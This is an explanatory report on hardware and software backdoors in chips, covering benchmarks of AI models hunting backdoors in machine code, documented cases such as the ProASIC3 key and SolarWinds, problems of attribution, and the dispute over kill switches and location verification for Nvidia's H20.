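In one successful case, Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in five minutes. The backdoor ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. The model found that one of the server's libraries used a function for running commands, and traced the calls to that function back to the backdoor. The library still contained the malicious function's name, which made the backdoor easier to find because it included the words "check debug header".

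In another test, seven added lines of code made a network server run commands from incoming packets. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran a command, but treated this as a normal feature of the server without checking where the command came from.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later table from the same benchmark, lists two models with a better balance between detection and false alarms:

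| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting | 46% | 0% |

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the benchmark has only eight tests on clean programs and ran each about three times. A model that wrongly flagged one clean program in ten would still make no mistakes in 24 such runs about 8 per cent of the time. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent for practical use. Demonstrating that would require checking about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

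As with chip designs, false alarms matter so much because backdoors are rare. If one program in a thousand had a backdoor, Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise about 350 false alarms for every backdoor it found. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) proposes making the model prove its finding. The tester hides a secret string where an intruder shouldn't be able to reach it, and ordinary software checks whether the model has obtained the string. This would work for the network server, because the model could send it a malicious packet, but not for XZ, because the model would need the attacker's private key.

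The four programs were also open source, so the models may have seen the clean versions during training. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source code. Backdoors in a GPU's private firmware would probably be harder for them to find.

However, Quesma's table includes no model newer than early 2026, and later models are better at analysing unfamiliar machine code. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), updated that August, uses 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them. For each program, models must complete six tasks that test whether they can work out what it does. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six for five of the six firmware examples, but in only 8 per cent of malware cases. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, completed all six for two of the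 firmware examples. Many of the malware examples had protections against analysis, such as encrypted code that becomes readable only while it runs, but the firmware examples apparently had none. An attacker could protect a backdoor in the same way, although heavily disguised code in otherwise ordinary firmware might itself look suspicious.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), however, found that newer or more expensive models weren't reliably better. It tested nine models on 88 puzzles, each of which required finding a secret in a compiled program. On hard puzzles, the models could map a program's structure but often failed to work out what the program did. Giving them more time or money seldom helped. Neither *Reveree* nor Vals AI's benchmark measures how well the models find backdoors, so neither provides an up-to-date detection rate.

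### Compared with inspecting hardware

| | Circuitry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one inspection | About 40 hours of imaging and computing for a small 28-nanometre chip, plus the chip | A few dollars for an AI search, plus experts' time to check alarms |
| How long a clean result stays valid | As long as the chip is in use | Until the code changes |
| Whether the owner can remove a backdoor | Only by replacing the chip | Yes, if the chip accepts clean code |

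Claude Opus 4.6 cost $420.32 for 98 runs, or about $4.30 each, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*. The average run took 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 Codex cost about $1.50 per run. A higher price didn't guarantee a better answer. In Quesma's *dropbear brokenauth detect negative2*, which compares 23 models on one clean program, Claude Opus 4.6 spent $14.01 per run and raised a false alarm in two thirds of its runs, while the cheapest model correctly cleared the program for a cent. (A model that never reported anything would also have cleared it.)

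At an assumed $100 an hour, the roughly 30,000 hours needed to image one of the largest GPUs would cost $3 million. If a customer instead used AI to search 20 programs in each monthly firmware and driver release for five years, the 1,200 searches would cost about $5,200 at $4.30 each. If 17 per cent of the searches produced a false alarm and each alarm took an expert a day to dismiss, the experts would cost another $163,000 at the same hourly rate. That cost would be lower if experts could dismiss repeated alarms about unchanged code more quickly. Software inspection is far cheaper in this example, but the search might miss half the backdoors.

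If an inspection finds no backdoor in a chip's circuitry, that result lasts because nobody can rewrite the circuit. But if the inspection destroys the chip, the result is useful only for other chips from the same masks, and the customer has to trust that nobody has swapped those chips. A clean result for code applies to every identical copy, but an update can make it obsolete at any time. The customer can use attestation to check whether the inspected version is still in use.

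Removing a software backdoor can take longer than installing the clean version. Distributors withdrew the affected XZ releases within days, but Collin had to review almost three years of commits and did not publish a clean release until 29 May 2024. Old copies can also stay in circulation. Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that in August 2025 the security company Binarly found that several Debian images (ready-made copies of the system) still contained the backdoor. Debian's developers declined to remove them, describing them as historical development versions that nobody should use on real systems.

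A chip's owner may have fewer options than a Linux distributor. If the vendor planted the backdoor and refused to sign a clean version of the software, the owner might have to replace the chip, as with a hardware backdoor.

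## Have backdoors been found in real chips, and could anyone say who put them there?

Researchers have found hidden functions in several chips already on sale. In the clearest cases, the chip's maker had built the function in, and people still argue about why. Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan that a foundry added without the designer's knowledge.

The Clipper chip, the oldest case, is easy to attribute because the US government announced the chip and its purpose in 1993. Two government agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. With each encrypted message, the chip sent a block of data identifying which key the agencies needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block from forgery. A user could try random blocks until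 one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then send messages that the agencies couldn't read.

### The key in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip into which customers load their own circuit designs. It came from the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought, and is common in military and industrial equipment. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) showed that someone could read these designs back out of the chip, although Actel had promised that nobody could.

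The researchers worked through the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection that engineers use to test and program chips. They got some of the port's commands from Actel's design software, then sent the chip other commands in many combinations and measured its power use. One undocumented function required a 128-bit key, which the chip protected against power measurement about as well as it protected the customer's own passcode. They estimated that extracting this key with ordinary equipment would take about 2,000 years. Their own, more sensitive technique took a day. The key unlocked many hidden functions, including the one for reading designs back out.

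Microsemi at first denied that any designed feature of the chip would let someone get round a customer's security, as New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reports. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reproduces more of the exchange. Microsemi said that it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped, and that only the customer's passcode could open it. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, which the company hadn't told customers about. They also said that the same key worked in three of Microsemi's other product families, and that they could extract the passcode too. According to Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Microsemi later confirmed that the researchers had found the factory test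 interface.

Skorobogatov and Woods insist that the backdoor was deliberate, because Actel's own design software contains traces of it. This is good evidence that engineers built the function on purpose, but not that they meant to use it against customers. Woods also worked for the company that owned the new technique, and that company stood to gain from a dramatic result. Schneier quotes another researcher, who suggested that Actel had bought a ready-made JTAG block without knowing everything it could do, but thought it more likely that Actel knew about the function and regarded it as a debugging feature. It was still a hardware backdoor by the definition used here, because it was a deliberate way around the chip's protections and Actel had told customers that no such way existed.

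An early draft appeared online in May 2012, and a summary of the project described the chip as an American military chip manufactured in China. News reports and blogs concluded that a Chinese factory had inserted the backdoor. Skorobogatov replied that neither researcher had ever said so. Softpedia's *A plot against the US or a clever scenario* even called Microsemi, an American company, "the Chinese manufacturer".

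The traces in the design software point to Actel or one of its suppliers, because a foundry could hardly have made Actel's program refer to a circuit that Actel didn't know about. The researcher Schneier quotes also considered the function too complex for a foundry to add, but pointed out that a foundry could easily flip a single bit. If Actel had meant to leave the function switched off, someone at the foundry could have switched it back on that way.

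### Intel's disable bit

Intel explained most of what outsiders wanted to know about the hidden bit that turns off its Management Engine. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes how three researchers at Positive Technologies found the bit in 2017. They had worked out how to unpack the engine's compressed firmware, and were reading configuration files from the tools that Intel supplies to motherboard makers. One field was named "reserve_hap", and a comment beside it gave the full name, High Assurance Platform. The researchers searched the web and linked the name to an NSA trusted-computing programme. When they set the bit, the engine still started the computer but then stopped responding to commands.

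Intel replied that equipment makers had asked for the change because their customers were evaluating the US government's programme. Intel said it had done only limited testing of the mode and didn't officially support it. The Register received the same statement for its article *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017).

The statement settles who made the change and gives a believable reason. The researchers thought that government agencies wanted to reduce the risk of leaks. In this mode the firmware also changes a setting in Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up code, but the researchers couldn't find out what the setting does.

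### The key shared by Fudan's cards

Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes chips for contactless cards that work like NXP's MIFARE Classic, a common type of door card. Its FM11RF08S, released in 2020, was supposed to resist every known attack that uses only the card. Teuwen (2024, *MIFARE Classic*) sent the chip a range of commands and found that it answered some it should have refused. These commands required a key other than the two that customers set for each section of the card's memory.

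Teuwen guessed that the unknown key was the same for every section, which made the key possible to calculate, and found it two minutes later. It worked on every FM11RF08S Teuwen could test. Someone with the key can read all the stored data, even data the customer has marked as unreadable, but Teuwen found no way to change anything with it. The key also makes the customer's own keys much easier to recover. Recovering all 32 took between 40 seconds and 33 minutes in Teuwen's tests, depending on which keys the customer had reused.

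An older Fudan chip, the FM11RF08, had the same function with a different key. That key also worked on a chip from Infineon and on two that NXP made between about 1998 and 2001. Teuwen asked what to make of this but didn't answer.

The older key may have come with a design that Fudan copied or otherwise obtained. In 2001 Fudan applied for a patent that appears to describe the MIFARE cipher, which outsiders didn't reverse-engineer publicly until 2008. The extra commands probably came from the design. Later NXP chips from factories in the Netherlands, New York and Shanghai all accepted them, though only with the customer's ordinary keys. If a foundry had added the commands, all three factories would have had to make the same change.

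Copying is a weaker explanation for the FM11RF08S's backdoor. That backdoor has a new key, so someone probably knew about it and decided to keep it while making the rest of the chip more secure. *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024), published by Teuwen's employer, Quarkslab, reports a third key specific to another Fudan chip. The backdoor was deliberate, but its purpose could have been factory testing, recovering data for customers or spying. Fudan's public documents mention improved security but not an extra key. A spy would find the backdoor useful mainly against cards whose readers were out of reach, since anyone with access to a matching reader can recover a MIFARE Classic card's keys without it.

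### Apple's registers and the ESP32's commands

In June 2023 Kaspersky revealed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected iPhones belonging to its own staff. That December it reported that the attackers' code wrote data, a destination address and a checksum to hardware registers that Apple hadn't documented and that its software didn't appear to use. The chip then put the data into memory that was supposed to be protected even from the core of the operating system. The method worked on several generations of iPhone processor, and Apple blocked it with a software update.

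Kaspersky guessed that the registers were for testing or debugging, or that Apple had left them in by mistake. It couldn't explain how the attackers had learned to use them. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) blamed US intelligence for the campaign and accused Apple of working with the NSA, but published no evidence. Apple said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products. The attackers needed to know how to calculate the checksum. They may have had inside information, but they could also have learned the method from a leak or by patient experiment, so their knowledge doesn't show that Apple helped them.

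A weaker claim concerns the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found a "backdoor" consisting of 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read and change the chip's memory. The chip's maker, Espressif, replied that they were debugging commands for testing. According to Yicai, Espressif also said that Tarlogic quickly removed the word "backdoor" from its announcement, while many news stories kept it.

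Espressif's explanation is convincing. The commands normally come from software already running on the device, so an intruder would first have to control the device, and that control would already let them do most of what the commands allow. The ProASIC3's key, in contrast, defeated a protection that customers had paid for. Espressif still promised an update that would let developers block the commands.

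### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips let intruders into the servers. Adding a part to a circuit board would not have required anyone to alter a chip's design or bribe a foundry.

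Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published a second article, which said that US officials had known for years about tampering with Supermicro's products and had kept it secret. Supermicro rejected that article too.

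The denials prove little on their own, because a company would probably deny such a story whether or not it was true. The same applies to Nvidia's denial over the H20, reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025). The lack of physical evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the first report. If altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, many engineers would have had the chance to photograph or keep one, yet eight years later nobody has publicly produced a board with the alleged chip on it. The report is therefore hard to believe as published, though a much smaller operation could have left no public trace.

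### Has anyone found a Trojan from a foundry?

In 2024, Sahu found "a striking lack" of publicly confirmed hardware backdoors, and discussed only the ProASIC3 and Supermicro cases in detail. Sahu also mentioned counterfeit Cisco routers with backdoors from around 2008. The FBI found about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco parts, some of them in military and government networks, but Cisco said it had found no sign of re-engineering in the counterfeits it examined.

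No case published up to December 2026 appears to confirm that a foundry secretly altered a customer's chip. Researchers created the new Trojans of 2026, such as the swapped cells that Dorschel and colleagues designed, to demonstrate what an attacker could do.

The silence could mean that foundry Trojans are rare or don't exist. But Sahu gives other possible reasons, such as that Trojans are hard to detect and that a backdoor is easy to pass off as an accidental flaw. A chip company that found one would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, since it might be unable to repair the chips it had sold. An intelligence agency might prefer to study a Trojan, or use it, without telling anyone.

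Researchers found the known hidden functions by sending commands to a chip, reading its firmware or observing an attack in progress. None of these discoveries came from photographing a chip and comparing it with its layout, which is the most direct way to find a change made at the foundry. Outsiders seldom have the layout, so they tend to find functions that respond to commands, which the designer usually put there.

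A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that inspectors photograph one chip design in every thousand and recognise an altered one nine times out of ten. Each altered design then has a 0.09 per cent chance of discovery. If there are m altered designs, the chance that inspectors find none of them is

(1 − 0.0009)^m

| Altered designs on the market | Chance that inspectors find none |
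|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

Nobody publishes the actual inspection rate, so one in a thousand is only an assumption. At that rate, a hundred altered designs would probably escape notice, but several thousand would not. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against backdoors that would draw attention when used. If someone had used a kill switch to disable many machines, their owners would have noticed, even if finding the cause took a long time.

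### Who could have put the circuit there?

People often say that hardware backdoors are easier to attribute than software ones, because few companies can alter a chip and the alteration leaves physical evidence. An investigator who finds a malicious circuit can look for it in the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. If it isn't there, someone added it later, either while making the masks and the chip or by swapping the chip in transit. If it is there, the suspects are the designer, the suppliers of its ready-made blocks and the makers of its design tools.

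If the circuit is inside a block bought from a supplier, the investigator can examine other companies' chips that use the same block. Finding the circuit in all of them would suggest that the supplier added it. If it appears in only one company's chips, someone at that company is more likely to have added it, though the supplier could have targeted that one customer. The company's internal records might then show who changed that part of the design, and when.

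However, an outside investigator has to get the layout and the records from the suspects. A guilty designer could hand over a layout without the malicious circuit, making the foundry look responsible. The foundry could defend itself by producing the file it had received, but each side might accuse the other of altering its copy unless both had signed the file when they exchanged it. Skorobogatov and Woods note that outsiders usually have to treat a chip as a black box. Outsiders can find an undocumented feature without knowing who inserted it or at what stage.

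Even a short list of suspect companies can include a great many people. Schneier, in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, argues that thousands of people could each slip a backdoor into a finished product, acting alone. A circuit doesn't show who drew it, and by the time anyone finds it, the engineer may have left and the company may have deleted its old records. The company can also say that the circuit was for debugging, as Espressif did about its commands, and this will often be true.

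A software backdoor has more possible culprits than one in a chip, because an intruder can alter software from another country under a false name. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group who planted the XZ Utils backdoor under the name Jia Tan. But software attackers usually have to rent servers, log in to other people's machines and communicate with their own code, all of which can leave evidence. They also reuse programs and techniques, so investigators can compare one attack with another.

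### SolarWinds and Juniper

The SolarWinds attack left a lot of evidence. In December 2020 the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to an update for Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. Intruders had put a program on SolarWinds' build system that replaced one of Orion's source files during compilation. Up to 18,000 customers received an update with the backdoor, and the intruders then broke further into a much smaller number, including about nine US government agencies. To do this they had to register web addresses, send commands to the backdoor and log in to victims' accounts, all of which investigators could trace.

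On 15 April 2021, four months after the discovery, the US government formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. It said its intelligence agencies had high confidence in this conclusion, which Britain and other allies supported. Russia denied responsibility. The governments didn't publish all their evidence, and some of it may have come from spying on the SVR. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service had earlier broken into the same hacking group's network and watched its members through a security camera.

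Investigators relying on the code alone might have blamed the wrong agency. In January 2021 Kaspersky reported that the SolarWinds backdoor shared several unusual features with Kazuar, an older spying program. Other researchers had linked Kazuar to Turla, a group that Western governments associate with the FSB, not the SVR. Kaspersky suggested that the two groups might have shared a supplier or a programmer, or that the SolarWinds attackers had copied the features to mislead investigators.

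Attributing the Juniper backdoors took much longer. In December 2015 Juniper, a network equipment maker, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on some of its firewalls. One change let anyone with a particular password log in as an administrator. The password looked like ordinary debugging code, so a programmer could easily have overlooked it.

The other change was smaller and older. ScreenOS used Dual EC, the random number generator at issue in the NSA's reported contract with RSA. Whoever chooses Dual EC's fixed constant can keep a matching secret that makes the output predictable. Juniper had chosen its own constant in 2008, but someone replaced it in 2012. Anyone who knew the new secret could then read the encrypted connections they intercepted from a firewall.

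Juniper didn't publicly name a culprit. Reuters reported in 2020 that the company had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government was responsible. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Juniper's own investigation had blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government, and that the Pentagon had wanted Dual EC in the product. If both reports are right, hackers linked to the Chinese government took over a weakness that the Pentagon had encouraged. But no government has formally confirmed this account, and one of the reporters on the Bloomberg story had also worked on the Supermicro articles.

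The Juniper attackers had two advantages. Their first change was three years old when Juniper announced it, so some of the logs had probably gone. More importantly, they could exploit the altered constant just by listening to the firewall's traffic, with no contact in either direction, so the firewall's logs wouldn't show who was reading it. The SolarWinds backdoor, by contrast, regularly contacted a server that its attackers controlled.

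How an attacker uses a backdoor may affect attribution more than whether it is in hardware or software. Becker and colleagues' weakened random number generator would let an attacker listen in without contacting the chip, as the Juniper attackers could. Triggering a circuit that waits for a network packet would leave evidence if the victim recorded the traffic. The only evidence of an unused backdoor would be its own circuitry or code.

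### From the product to the person

In each case below, investigators identified the affected product. They were less successful at finding which organisation had made the change, and least successful at naming the person or state behind it.

| Case | Who made the change | Person or state behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 key | Actel or one of its suppliers | Individuals unknown, with no evidence of a state |
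| Intel's disable bit | Intel | Equipment makers asked for it because of a US government programme |
| Newer Fudan card key | Probably Fudan | Unknown |
| Apple's registers | Almost certainly Apple | Individuals unknown; Russia's FSB blamed US intelligence for the attack on iPhones |
| XZ Utils | "Jia Tan" | Unknown |
| SolarWinds | Intruders in the build system | Russia's SVR, according to the US and its allies |
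| Juniper | Intruders who could alter the source code | Hackers linked to China, according to Bloomberg |

The claim that software backdoors are harder to attribute is strongest when attribution means identifying an organisation. The undisclosed functions in the chips almost certainly came from the makers or their suppliers, whereas the three software backdoors came from people who had infiltrated a project or a company. But this isn't a fair test of the two technologies, because it compares features that makers built with attacks by outsiders. A Trojan secretly added at a foundry might be just as hard to attribute as the Juniper code.

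Firmware for a modern chip also has fewer possible authors than most software. If the chip accepts only signed code, a backdoor with a valid signature must have passed through the vendor's signing process or been signed by someone else with the vendor's key. The suspects are therefore the vendor, its suppliers and anyone who has broken into either, which is not many more than for a circuit. But a vendor that planted the backdoor itself could blame intruders, and the SolarWinds and Juniper cases would make that excuse believable. It would be less convincing for a circuit that the vendor's own engineers had spent months testing.

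Hardware backdoors are not clearly easier than software ones to trace to a person or a state. Governments formally accused another state in two of the cases in the table. The US and its allies blamed Russia for SolarWinds, a software attack that had left evidence on many networks. Russia blamed the US for the iPhone attacks that used Apple's registers, but gave outsiders no evidence to assess. Some of the firmest answers came from people who already knew who was responsible. The US government announced the Clipper chip, and Intel explained its disable bit when asked. Schneier states as a fact that the NSA intercepted Cisco routers on their way to the Syrian telephone company and altered them. Outsiders learned about such interceptions from the agency's leaked documents, not by examining the routers.

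## Do AI chips contain backdoors or kill switches?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that an Nvidia AI chip contains a hidden backdoor or kill switch. The best-known accusation concerns the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The accusation grew out of a public US plan to make exported chips reveal their location, so the dispute is partly about that proposal and partly about a secret control that may not exist.

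### The dispute over the H20

The American plan was a response to smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters add "chip security mechanisms" to advanced AI chips before shipping them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include regular check-ins with a server to confirm a chip's location, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman with a doctorate in physics, co-sponsored the bill in the House. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

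China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July 2025 that some foreign chips might contain backdoors that let the manufacturer control a device remotely. Ten days later the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and gave two reasons, neither of which was a finding about the H20 itself. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents.

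A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and any fines that followed would have been tiny for a company of Nvidia's size. The main danger to Nvidia was a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone a means of remote access or control. Its longer statement of 5 August also argued against the American proposals. Nvidia said that because its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, a built-in switch could give an attacker a single point from which to disable all of them. It compared a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), also published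 on 5 August, reported that a senior US official had confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to make chips easier to locate.

On 10 August, Yuyuantiantan published its article on how the United States could install backdoors. Three days later, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers from Dell and Super Micro. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, says the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. If the report is right, US officials were secretly tracking some AI chips that summer, but with separate devices that an owner could find and throw away. The report does not support the idea of a circuit inside the H20.

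### What the Chinese article alleged

Yuyuantiantan described three ways to build a backdoor into the H20. Some have been demonstrated more fully than others.

The first was the shutdown circuit in the power management module, which could respond to temperature or voltage as well as running time. Such a circuit is possible, since researchers have built similar triggers into experimental circuits, though apparently not into a GPU. But the article's example of a 500-hour limit can't apply to every H20. A server that runs day and night reaches 500 hours in three weeks, and Chinese companies had been using H20s since 2024, so they would have noticed the failures long before the regulator summoned Nvidia. The chips could still contain a shutdown circuit with a longer limit or a different trigger.

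The cost of such a circuit and the ease of finding it also depend on where it is. The parts that regulate a GPU's voltage are usually separate components on the circuit board. Altering one of them would cost far less than changing the GPU, but inspectors could remove it and compare it with others of the same type. If the circuit were in the GPU, Nvidia would have to either make separate masks for the altered chips or accept the risk in chips sold worldwide. The H20 is widely understood to use the same silicon as the H100 with some cores switched off, so a circuit in that silicon would also be in chips sold to American customers.

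The second method was the boot check on location or authorisation, which could limit the chip's performance instead of stopping it. Code signing, which is in everyday use, already works in a similar way. A location check would be much harder to conceal. A GPU in a data centre has no satellite receiver and would have to get its location from the server it is plugged into or from a computer elsewhere. The customer owns the server and could make it report a false location. If the chip instead needed an outside computer's permission, it would stop working on an isolated network, and the customer would soon learn why. An authorisation that expired on a set date would be easier to hide until that date.

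The third method was to activate a backdoor through a CUDA update. This is possible for the same reasons that drivers are a good place to hide a backdoor, and in the SolarWinds attack a routine update carried a backdoor to thousands of organisations. Yuyuantiantan added that such a backdoor could collect files, log keystrokes and capture the screen. File theft is plausible if the malicious code runs on the server as well as the GPU, but keystroke logging would capture little because people seldom type directly on data-centre servers.

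| Alleged mechanism | Possible? | Demonstrated? | Published evidence from an H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown circuit in power management | Yes | Similar triggers in experimental circuits | None |
| Conditional boot check | Yes | Signature checks are routine; a secret location check is not | None |
| Activation through a CUDA update | Yes | Malicious updates to other products | None |

Yuyuantiantan did not publish a photograph of a circuit, an extract of firmware or a record of an H20 contacting an unexplained server. Its argument relied partly on motive. It cited a report on "on-chip governance" by the Center for a New American Security, which proposed that AI chips could need a licence renewed by their maker, confirm their location, record how their owners use them, or refuse to work in very large clusters. The article treated this as a mechanism that the United States had designed,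 but the report was a think tank's proposal.

The report said that AI chips from Nvidia and other companies already had many of the functions such controls would need, although some were not active. These functions make a secret control easier to build than in a chip without secure start-up or protected keys. Their presence is weak evidence that one exists, because they also protect customers from thieves and intruders.

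The report also suggested exempting cooperative companies from some export controls, and Yuyuantiantan found it suspicious that the US government had let Nvidia sell the H20 again. But according to Geopolitechs, American officials had publicly given a different reason, describing the H20 as a fourth-rate product whose sale could slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei.

Chinese laboratories have had plenty of H20s to examine, and no one has published a finding of a backdoor. That is some evidence against a crude backdoor, such as one that regularly contacts a server, but much weaker evidence against a dormant circuit, which most inspections would miss.

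### How a signal's delay reveals a chip's location

Most American supporters of chip tracking favour a method that relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in data centres around the world. A landmark sends the chip a message and times the reply. Satellite positioning would be less suitable, because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and a smuggler can fake them.

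To prove its identity, the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The message should contain a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark then calculates

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − shortest possible signing time) / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets its reply after 5 milliseconds. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign the reply, the signals travelled for at most 4 milliseconds, or 2 in each direction. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. It therefore can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still.

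| Travel time, out and back | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum | Maximum distance in ordinary optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

Light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary fibre than in a vacuum, so the last column is usually closer to the truth. A regulator who wants to be certain should use the other column, because a smuggler might have a faster link, such as a chain of microwave towers.

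A quick reply rules out distant locations, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay signals. If congestion made the signals from Johor take 20 milliseconds, the test couldn't rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Officials could repeat the test and keep the fastest result, or run it from another landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald making the same limited claim, that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

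Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, they would have to extract its secret key and install it in a computer in Johor. It would be simpler to disconnect the chip so that it misses its checks. Regulators would have to investigate missed checks, even though honest owners also cause them by switching chips off, storing them or keeping them on isolated networks.

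The location check also can't show who is using a chip. A company in China could rent time on a GPU that never left Malaysia, and the GPU would pass every check.

### What needs new circuitry

A delay check needs a protected key in the chip, code to answer the landmark and a network connection. The H100 already has a signing key for attestation, so a check on similar chips would probably not need new circuitry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, judged that a software-only version was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million over several years, which is less than the price of a 28-nanometre mask set.

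| Function | What it would need on a recent AI chip |
|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | New software or firmware, an existing protected key and outside servers |
| Refusal to start without a licence | New start-up firmware, plus a protected counter or clock if the licence expires |
| Record of how long the chip has run | Driver or firmware |
| Shutdown on command | Firmware that uses the chip's existing power controls |
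| Shutdown that clean firmware can't remove | New circuitry, or permanent code in the chip |
| More resistance to theft of the secret key | Probably new circuitry or packaging |

Most of the controls that worry Chinese officials would not require a hardware backdoor, because Nvidia could add them to chips already in use with a signed firmware update, unless customers refused to install it. New circuitry matters mainly for controls that have to keep working even when the chip's owner tries hard to disable them. Nvidia objects most strongly to "hardwiring" a kill switch, which it calls a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. A kill switch in signed firmware would be less permanent, but the user wouldn't control that either.

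### Cost, feasibility and what Nvidia has said

The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It considers physical inspections, video inspections, sending chips in by post, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. The criteria for a good method were that it be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four.

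The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with delay checks. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. In the model, this result held under every set of assumptions the team tried. But a delay check only shows that something may be wrong, so somebody still has to visit the data centre. The researchers therefore recommend using both, with a certified third party operating the landmark servers.

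They conclude that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. They seem less optimistic about the cost than IAPS, but the two views may be compatible. The software could be cheap to write, but running servers in many countries, keeping records as chips change hands and investigating alarms would add further costs each year.

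Industry has been more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account that November in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, and remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

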